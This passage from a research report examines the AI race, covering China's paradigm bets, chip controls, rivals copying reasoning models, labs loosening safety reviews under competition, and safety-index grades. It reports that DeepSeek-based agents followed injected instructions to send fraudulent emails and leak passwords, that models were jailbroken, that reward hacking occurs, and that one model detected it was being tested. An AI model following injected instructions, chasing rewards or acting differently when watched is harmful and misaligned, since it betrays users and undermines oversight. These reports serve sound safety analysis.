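The routes are also less separate than their supporters sometimes imply. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo has said that a language model can serve as a robot's brain, and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao expects large models to remain the foundation for embodied AI. If they are right, embodied AI would be as much a new market for the leader's technology as a paradigm shift. Brain-inspired chips could weaken the leader's position more, but they are much further from matching current systems.

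### Where the money goes

China has published no overall budget for these routes, so their funding can only be roughly compared with that of language models. The most quoted figure, 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion), is Beijing's target for the size of the embodied AI industry in 2027, not a research budget. *Embodied AI* (Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, 2025) reports that provinces are also directing investment to local companies.

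Psibot, a Shanghai company that builds world models for robots, had raised about $300 million by July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'*). Z.ai, best known for its language models, raised more than $500 million from its stock-market listing in January. Both sums are small next to the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that the internet company Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Alibaba can use some of those data centers for robots, but language models and other cloud services will take most of their capacity for now.

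Company counts can overstate China's investment in embodied AI relative to large language models, because a company that makes robot hands needs far less money than one that trains a leading language model. Beijing's Haidian district has 297 embodied AI companies, according to Hannas and colleagues, while an earlier count found just over 90 developers of large models there. The academic work on embodied AI is also modest. A keyword search covering January 2022 to September 2025 found at most 199 papers on the subject from the 12 most productive Chinese institutions combined.

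These figures suggest that China spends much more on language models than on the alternatives. The alternatives look like a hedge, but they can still be wasteful. In November 2025 China's planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots, many of them very similar. This resembles the disk drive industry, where many entrants failed.

### Whether chip controls push China to new approaches

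The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since then. Qian argues that the resulting shortage gives Chinese developers a reason to favor theories of AI in which computing power matters less. Embodied AI then becomes a "potential leapfrog" that makes use of China's factories. This fits Andrews' model, in which a follower turns to a "crazy" method once the leader's method becomes too expensive.

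Some Chinese scientists connect the case for other approaches to AI with China's limited compute. In *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology*, the computer scientist Guojie Li (2025) discusses the limits of scaling up models together with ways out of China's compute shortage. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, goes further. In an interview translated in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that a US-dominated narrative presents data, compute and chips as insurmountable barriers for other countries. He wants China to model human cognition and learn from small amounts of data.

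But many of the bets are older than the export controls. Zhu founded his institute in 2020, and Bo Zhang of Tsinghua University began working on embodied AI in the 1980s. China's electric car policy also shows that it looks for ways around a leader's strengths even without an export ban. The number of Chinese papers on embodied AI did start to rise steadily in 2023, soon after the controls began. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls, which gave researchers everywhere a reason to attach language models to robots, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the controls caused the rise.

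The companies that most need chips have stayed with language models, though they should have been among the first to leave if the chip shortage were driving developers away. Qian notes that Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are all investing more in coding agents, which are built on language models. DeepSeek works on models that take several kinds of input but shows little interest in robots. These companies have mainly responded to the shortage by using chips more efficiently.

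Embodied AI still needs chips. The self-driving taxi that the carmaker Geely showed in Beijing in April 2026 runs on chips from the American companies Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Caixin. Beijing's plan for embodied AI includes developing domestic chips, so officials evidently see this dependence as a weakness.

There is better evidence that the chip controls slow China down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. China's small share of the world's AI compute and its models' lag behind American ones also suggest that the controls are working, though the lag is partly due to American companies having more money and starting earlier.

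The two views are compatible. Suppose a year's spending gives a developer 10 units of progress on language models or 6 on robots. If chip controls cut the first figure to 5, the developer switches to robots and makes 6 units. The controls have pushed it towards a new approach and also slowed it by 40%. They would backfire only if the new approach later improved much faster than the old one and the leader was slow to adopt it. On present evidence, the controls mainly slow China and add some support to bets it was already making.

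### Safety rules while the bets are running

China has tightened its AI rules while backing these alternatives. Since 2023, providers of public chatbots have had to register them and assess their security. In September 2025, a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect, and the government published a new version of its nonbinding AI safety framework, which covers loss of control over AI and AI help with weapons as well as more familiar problems. In December 2025, regulators proposed rules for chatbots that imitate people, including protections for users who become emotionally dependent on them. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks and supervision of AI safety.

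China has also tightened its oversight of embodied AI. In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi electric car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The industry ministry then told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems can do and to test software updates properly before releasing them. The government still approved more advanced self-driving cars later that year, so it was restricting careless use rather than the technology itself.

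It would be wrong to attribute this caution to the alternative routes. Chinese officials have strong reasons to control chatbots whatever they think of robots, above all because chatbots can give politically unwelcome answers. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, and many of the rules cover both. The rules apply to the public services of all AI companies, including those that work only on language models. Still, they are evidence against the expectation that a state that is behind will remove safety rules to catch up.

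Some supporters of the alternatives present them as safer. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Zhu's proposal for AI with built-in values, which would guide what it learns and which tasks it sets itself. Zhu argues that people can't trust large models because the models have no human values and nobody can interpret how they work. His criticism that they also lack mathematical reasoning is now out of date. His institute's test for general AI scores values along five dimensions, from self-interest to the interests of a group, but a good score would not prove that a system will act on those values in a new situation. A system designed to share the Chinese state's values could also be safe by the government's standards but harmful to people who disagree with the government.

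The worked examples assumed that a paradigm jump might make some existing safety work less useful, and a move to robots would do so. China's standard assessment for chatbots uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, mostly about illegal, biased or otherwise unwanted content. An inspector learns little from it about whether a robot will notice a child behind a door. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence lists embodied safety among 15 key research areas, while Beijing's action plan, as Hannas and colleagues summarize it, includes sites for testing robots but no separate task for safety. Developers that put 10,000 robots to work by 2027 would therefore rely on safety methods that researchers are still developing.

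## ChatGPT and reasoning models: two changes of technique among AI leaders

Chinese developers' bets on robots and brain-like chips are unresolved, but the outcomes of two earlier changes of technique among language model developers are known. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google needed about three years to recover its position. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length, and several rivals had their own within months.

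### OpenAI's bet on scale

In the late 2010s Google had far more researchers, computing power and money than OpenAI, which began as a small nonprofit. Google's researchers also invented the transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI bet that making transformers larger and training them on more text would keep improving them.

The research risk was smaller than it looked because OpenAI could test the idea cheaply. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls as training compute grows. The loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so ten times as much compute reduced it by about 11%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this pattern held across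 six orders of magnitude. OpenAI could therefore use small models to predict how well a large one would perform. Later that year it presented GPT-3, more than 100 times the size of GPT-2.

Google had also built a conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021, but didn't release it to the public. Fortune (2023) described Google as more cautious about who could use its AI. Google also had more to lose, since false answers could damage its reputation and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for search advertisements. The threat to advertising is a form of the cannibalization that Igami measured in disk drives, though it is hard to tell how much of Google's delay it explains.

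### Google's "code red"

In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red". Chief executive Sundar Pichai reassigned teams to build and release AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. Google also told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT.

The response extended to safety and ethics review. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried a report, based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees, that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its review process. According to an internal Google presentation, the green lane pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects faster. Google would also help product teams conduct their own reviews, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. At Meta, employees circulated memos urging the company to speed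 up its own approvals.

This is good evidence that Google meant to accept more risk, but it doesn't show which checks the company dropped. After announcing its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, Google still gave it to selected testers before opening a waiting list to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21, almost four months after ChatGPT appeared. The haste was visible mainly in the publicity. An advertisement showed Bard making a false statement about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

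OpenAI, the challenger, was more patient at this point. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. But its partner Microsoft, which was far behind Google in search, put an early version of GPT-4 into Bing in February. The chatbot threatened some users and told others that it loved them, and Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges.

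In the worked examples, a jump that levels a race with a wide gap makes both sides less careful. Google and Microsoft fit that prediction better than OpenAI does. OpenAI may have had less reason to hurry because it didn't yet know a chatbot would be so popular.

### How Google caught up

Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in April 2023 and released its first Gemini models that December. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, four points above OpenAI's GPT-5, according to data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The next month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own.

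Most of Google's assets had kept their value. Its researchers already understood transformers, its own chips could train them, and its advertising income paid for the effort. A company without that income might not have survived three years of catching up. OpenAI kept hundreds of millions of users after losing its technical lead, so the episode added a strong competitor to the race without removing Google.

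### Training models to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in preview on September 12, 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, whereas an ordinary language model starts its answer immediately. In that reasoning, o1 can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. On a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

OpenAI explained little about how it had trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in detail when it released DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025. Developers still pretrain a model by having it predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, on problems whose answers a program can check.

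Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to a problem and four are correct. The program gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. DeepSeek's method subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for a correct solution and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training then makes the steps in the correct solutions more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. This method doesn't require human-written examples of reasoning. A version that DeepSeek trained without them improved from 16% to 71% on the same mathematics contest.

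If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. The technique therefore works best on a model that can already solve some hard problems, so a developer's earlier investment in pretraining keeps much of its value.

In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer compared models' pretraining loss with their capability. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

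| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was much better at predicting text but less capable than o3. Reasoning had thus reduced the value of scale alone, as a paradigm jump would. But OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from this, had made the change itself and could combine the new technique with its larger models.

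### How quickly rivals copied reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to make it harder for competitors to copy. It gained little time by doing so.

| Developer | First reasoning model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 | 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 165 |

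The full R1 followed o1-preview by 130 days and roughly matched the finished o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek later said R1's extra training cost about $294,000, on top of some $6 million for the base model's final training run. These figures exclude failed experiments, salaries and chip purchases. OpenAI also said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Even so, a technique that costs so little to add to an existing model is hard to keep exclusive, especially once someone publishes the method, as DeepSeek did along with the model itself.

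DeepSeek did not become the leader. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months.

The technique did give OpenAI a temporary advantage over its American rivals. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in about April 2024, roughly when reasoning models rose. In late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI's models had sped up at that point. OpenAI overtook its rivals and stayed ahead for a while. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, and it then caught up.

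He suspects that Anthropic was late in applying reinforcement learning on a large scale. If so, a developer can copy the basic technique in five months and still need another year to get the full benefit. His explanation fits the timing, but data on individual companies are sparse, and Anthropic had already made some gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss as Claude 3.6 Sonnet, yet it raised Anthropic's capability score from 133 to 140.5.

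Others explain Anthropic's acceleration differently. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute. On any of these accounts, Anthropic caught up without finding a replacement for language models.

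### What leaders did on safety

A week after R1 appeared, Altman responded to DeepSeek's success by writing that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, but it had already planned to do so around then, so Altman's statement is weak evidence that the schedule changed.

In April 2025, testers who had once had months to look for dangers in OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that they now had days. One GPT-4 tester had been given six months, while some o3 testers had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That would explain some of the reduction, but automated tests can't fully replace time for people to explore a model, since the GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competitive pressure in general,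 which had many sources besides DeepSeek.

Leaders also changed their safety policies to account for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

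Anthropic had adopted a similar clause in October 2024, before R1. It reasoned that if a rival was about to create the same danger, lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total danger. Tan's model of the suicide region relies on the same idea. But a developer may be wrong about what its rival is about to do, and two systems with weak safeguards give criminals more opportunities than one. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

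These clauses apply when a rival is dangerous, not merely when it is catching up. A trailing developer with a weak model and poor safeguards would not normally trigger them, but it might if it reached the frontier through a paradigm shift. The clauses would then permit the leader to become less careful when the race was closest.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Time reported that the company would instead delay development if its executives believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to give more attention to security and alignment research. At the time, an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186 on the company's capability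 index, compared with 179 for Fable 5.2 and 176 for OpenAI's best public model. This fits the prediction that a leader takes more care when it has a comfortable lead. But Anthropic tested its own models under more favorable settings than OpenAI's, and it didn't have scores for OpenAI's strongest unreleased model.

The new technique also changed the safety problem. Monitoring software can inspect a model's reasoning if it is readable, though OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to read. Reinforcement learning with a badly designed reward can also teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of kinds of tasks, and a mistake in any of them can have this effect.

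Some proposed safeguards were designed for the older technique. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan adds that such a limit could push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's automated audits, its larger pretrained models behaved better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

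### Official tests of DeepSeek's safeguards

CAISI published its main evaluation of DeepSeek's safeguards on September 30, 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models, including two versions of R1, with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8%.

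CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they had to work with. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' passwords.

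The US Commerce Department presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance, so readers have reason to check it carefully. But the difference on jailbreaks is too large to come from small choices in the method. It also doesn't seem to arise just because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, since the American group included gpt-oss, which is open-weight too.

CAISI's results show that DeepSeek, a trailing developer, released models with much weaker safeguards, but not whether it cut safety work to catch up. CAISI tested the finished models and didn't measure the time or money DeepSeek had spent on protecting them. DeepSeek may never have had a large safety team to cut. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not safeguards, so we don't know from it whether DeepSeek has improved them.

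### The first-mover advantage of the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that developers will probably keep using the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. They define it broadly as learning and search that use growing amounts of computation and data, along with algorithms that use both more efficiently. Reasoning models clearly fit this definition, so the change that o1 brought was an advance within the current paradigm.

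Their argument about possible successors has three parts:

- The current paradigm has a first-mover advantage. Developers have increased the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year, and they have built data centers that a different approach could not use as efficiently. Universities and companies have also trained a large workforce in the current methods.
- While the current paradigm keeps improving, investors have less reason to pay for alternatives, which are riskier and take longer to produce results. Switching could also leave developers with expensive assets they can no longer use.
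- No mature alternative comes close to the current paradigm's performance or rate of progress.

They acknowledge that a cheaper approach becomes more attractive if the cost of frontier models keeps growing exponentially, but they still expect the current paradigm to receive the vast majority of research investment.

The argument makes a jump to a new paradigm look less likely in the next few years, which matters for a trailing developer that can only profit from a jump if it comes before the leader finishes. But the argument compares paradigms, not companies, so it is much less useful for predicting who would win after a jump. If a new approach did make existing data centers and skills obsolete, the leader would have the most to lose and the strongest reason to delay switching. In the models of Reinganum and of Brezis and colleagues, a newcomer gets ahead because the leader has less reason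 to switch.

Shah and colleagues accept that after a real change of paradigm, many of their safety plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. The change to reasoning models was much milder. Developers could keep most of their existing safety methods and had time to adapt.

### Whether better algorithms help whoever has more compute

Algorithmic improvements let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. A trailing developer can therefore match last year's best model with about a third of the compute. But the leader can use the same techniques to train a better model, so these improvements alone don't necessarily close the gap.

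The gap may even widen if an improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that it helps more at higher levels of compute. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Copying that technique would hardly help a developer that had enough compute for only the small run.

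*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past progress in pretraining to two changes of this sort. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, and the second was training smaller models on more text with the same compute. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the paper reconstructs at 2023 levels of compute.

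According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the paper estimates that switching from an LSTM to a transformer was worth about a sixfold increase in compute in training runs of 10^15 operations, and a 28-fold increase in runs of 10^17. In that range, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. If a leader has ten times as much compute as a trailing developer and both switch from LSTMs to transformers, the leader's advantage grows from tenfold to about 22-fold, measured by the compute an LSTM would have needed.

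Other research finds that a trailing developer has more to gain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) agrees that transformers depend on compute, but identifies several important improvements that don't depend on it, such as FlashAttention, which runs part of a transformer faster on a chip. Experiments at two small scales confirmed that such techniques help even when compute is scarce.

Better data may matter even more. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, all of which any developer could have used. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. But the study tested only pretraining, and its largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of what some frontier models need. Leading companies may also have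 private data better than anything public.

It is still unclear whether efficiency gains in frontier models depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses Meta's Llama models to estimate gains of about fivefold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to tenfold, but there was too little data to test for an effect of scale.

### What Anthropic's success depends on

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 seem at first to favor trailing developers. Kaplan wrote that most of the recent growth in capability has come from algorithmic progress, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than that in any single training run.

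A training run of that size is not especially expensive for a large company. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $140 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. The training run would account for about 1.4% of that.

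The rest goes to serving customers and research. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In Tadepalli's simple formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a developer with equally good researchers but a tenth of the research compute would progress only 35% as fast. The exponents are rough, but they may help explain why a company that knows how to train a frontier model cheaply could still fall behind in finding the next improvement.

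Leaders also keep their best techniques secret. McCandlish, now at Anthropic, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their figures, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). When METR assessed Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

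A trailing developer that finds a better approach can also keep it secret. But reasoning models spread within months even though OpenAI hid how its own worked, and a leader with more research compute can test more guesses about what its rival has done. If a new approach made Anthropic's secret techniques worthless, its chips would probably still be useful.

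## Trailing AI developers in 2026: new-paradigm bets and safety practice compared

If hope of a paradigm jump makes trailing developers patient, those betting on a new approach should behave differently from those chasing the leaders with the current one. AMI Labs and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) want to replace today's language models, while Meta and xAI are trying to catch up by building their own. The comparison is uneven because outsiders can test Meta's and xAI's products, while the new laboratories have few or none.

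### Founders who think language models will not be enough

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which builds world models. He argues that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

LeCun often supports this view with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has received about 10^14 bytes through its eyes. Developers train a large language model on about the same amount of text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. The comparison probably exaggerates how much a child learns from seeing, because one moment looks much like the next, and people blind from birth learn to reason well. But it shows that text is not the only large source of data.

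AMI Labs builds on the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes computation on details that nobody can predict, such as how a tree's leaves will move. JEPA turns each scene into a much shorter list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts only the next scene's representation. An encoder E produces the representations, and a predictor P uses the current scene's representation and an action a to predict the next one. Training reduces the distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y), where x is the current scene and y is the scene that follows. An encoder that gave every scene the same representation would reduce this distance to zero and learn nothing, so researchers have to add something to training that keeps the representations different.

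Meta showed a version of this design, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025, when LeCun still worked there. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm that used it succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. The method therefore works on simple tasks but is a long way from replacing language models.

SSI's bet is harder to describe. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded the company in 2024. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he would not explain his technical ideas in detail, but he said he wants to solve the problem that current models generalize much worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique. He would expect a second student, who also does well but practices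 for only 100 hours, to have the better career.

Sutskever also argued that SSI has more compute for research than its size suggests, because large companies use much of theirs to serve customers. But by Tadepalli's formula, a developer with a twentieth of a leader's research compute and an equally good team would progress only 26% as fast. To keep pace, it would need an approach that produces about four times as much progress for the same effort.

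David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, has made a similar bet with his company Ineffable Intelligence. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Richard Sutton argued that systems trained on human data will struggle to go beyond what people already know. They want AI to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. The leaders already use reinforcement learning at large scale, so they could probably adopt this approach faster than they could adopt JEPA.

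These founders expect results to take years. LeCun predicted in January 2025 that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current type. Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is five to 20 years away. In the worked examples, a developer has no reason to be patient if it expects a jump only after the leader has finished. But LeCun sees no such deadline, because he doesn't think the leaders can finish with language models.

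Many people at the leading companies disagree with him about that deadline. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed in July, reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, language models may produce the next paradigm before the people advocating for it do.

### Meta and xAI on the leaders' path

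Meta and xAI are trying to catch up using methods that already work. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In July, Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, and xAI released Grok 4.5, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

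Meta and xAI both expect to win with resources. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised in July 2025 that its researchers would have more compute per person than anyone else's. Elon Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and predicted that within two to three years the cheapest place to run AI would be in space. If computing became much cheaper in orbit than on the ground and only SpaceX could do it there, the leaders' data centers would lose value, as they would in a paradigm shift, even though the way models are trained would not change.

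| Developer | Main bet | Money | Reason for expecting to get ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that predict representations | About $1 billion in its first funding round | Text alone can't teach a system how the world works |
| SSI | An undisclosed way to make AI generalize better | About $3 billion by April 2025 | New ideas now matter more than scale |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience instead of human data | About $1.1 billion in its first funding round | Human data limits what current models can learn |
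| Meta | Language models with more compute | $115–135 billion in planned capital spending for 2026, as of January | The most compute per researcher |
| xAI | Language models with more compute | $20 billion in its January 2026 funding round | Cheaper compute, eventually in orbit |

AMI Labs' first funding round would pay for about three days of Meta's planned capital spending. A developer with so much less money than the leaders could not win by copying them, so it must try something different or stay out of the race. A distant follower in Andrews' model faces the same choice.

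### Measuring safety practice from outside

AI developers seldom disclose how much they spend on safety, so outsiders rely on substitutes such as published policies, test results, known safety staff and incidents. These are imperfect because a company can publish an impressive policy and ignore it, or do careful work that it never describes.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked nine developers how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. Five answered the survey, but only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, more than ten. Meta named two safety teams instead, and OpenAI and Anthropic also listed teams. xAI did not return the survey, though it had for every earlier edition.

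The Future of Life Institute uses the survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which independent experts grade companies on their safety practice. The index mainly covers companies that have released highly capable models, so neither AMI Labs nor SSI has a grade. A laboratory without a product also has little that can be tested in the usual ways, such as by trying to jailbreak a chatbot or looking for harm to users. The usual measures therefore can't show whether these laboratories are very careful about safety or have hardly thought about it.

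California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large. A laboratory that sells nothing could therefore achieve a paradigm shift without having to publish a safety framework.

### Grades in the Safety Index

Seven experts reviewed evidence up to June 3, 2026 for the summer edition of the index. They graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the results, counting an A as 4, a B as 3 and an F as 0.

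| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

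Every trailing developer in the index scored lower than every leader. The three leaders averaged about 2.3, while Meta and xAI averaged about 1.0. The other four trailing developers, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

This could mean that developers become less careful when they fall behind, but there are other possible explanations. The most capable models are potentially the most dangerous, so their developers have more to test. Leaders also face more questions from governments and business customers. And a well-managed company may be good at both building models and checking them.

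Meta and xAI are both behind, but they moved in opposite directions between the winter and summer editions. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and its grade from D to D+, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and from D to F. This is weak evidence that being behind does not determine how careful a developer is.

The grades also depend on what companies choose to disclose, which could favor those that are good at publicity. However, the companies rank in the same order when the information-sharing area is left out. With F counted as zero, the letter grades in the other five areas average 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI. The reviewers still relied mostly on public documents in those areas, so disclosure could affect these grades too.

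The institute's own views also enter into its grading. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. But a single indicator can't explain the gap between Meta and Anthropic, and the reviewers graded every company harshly, with none scoring above a C+ overall.

### Frameworks and tests before release

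Meta, xAI and the three leaders have all published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Reviewers praised Meta's analysis of how its models could cause harm but criticized the company for not disclosing the thresholds that would trigger action and for giving its board no power over releases. Meta told the institute that it had put most of its framework into practice.

xAI's framework is weaker. It gives nobody clear authority to stop a release and sets up no audit or oversight body, so one reviewer judged its thresholds to be effectively non-binding. Some of those thresholds were also lenient. In the version it published in August 2025, three months after its own deadline, xAI aimed for its models to lie less than half the time in a test of honesty under pressure. A numerical limit is easy to check, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass this one.

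Meta and xAI also differ in how they test their models and report the results. Meta published a safety report on Muse Spark and told the institute that it had released the same version it tested. Reviewers noted that it had conducted more evaluations than before, although it left out tests of whether the model can manipulate people. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and did not publish one until August. In the summer index, reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing, including no results on whether its model could help automate AI research.

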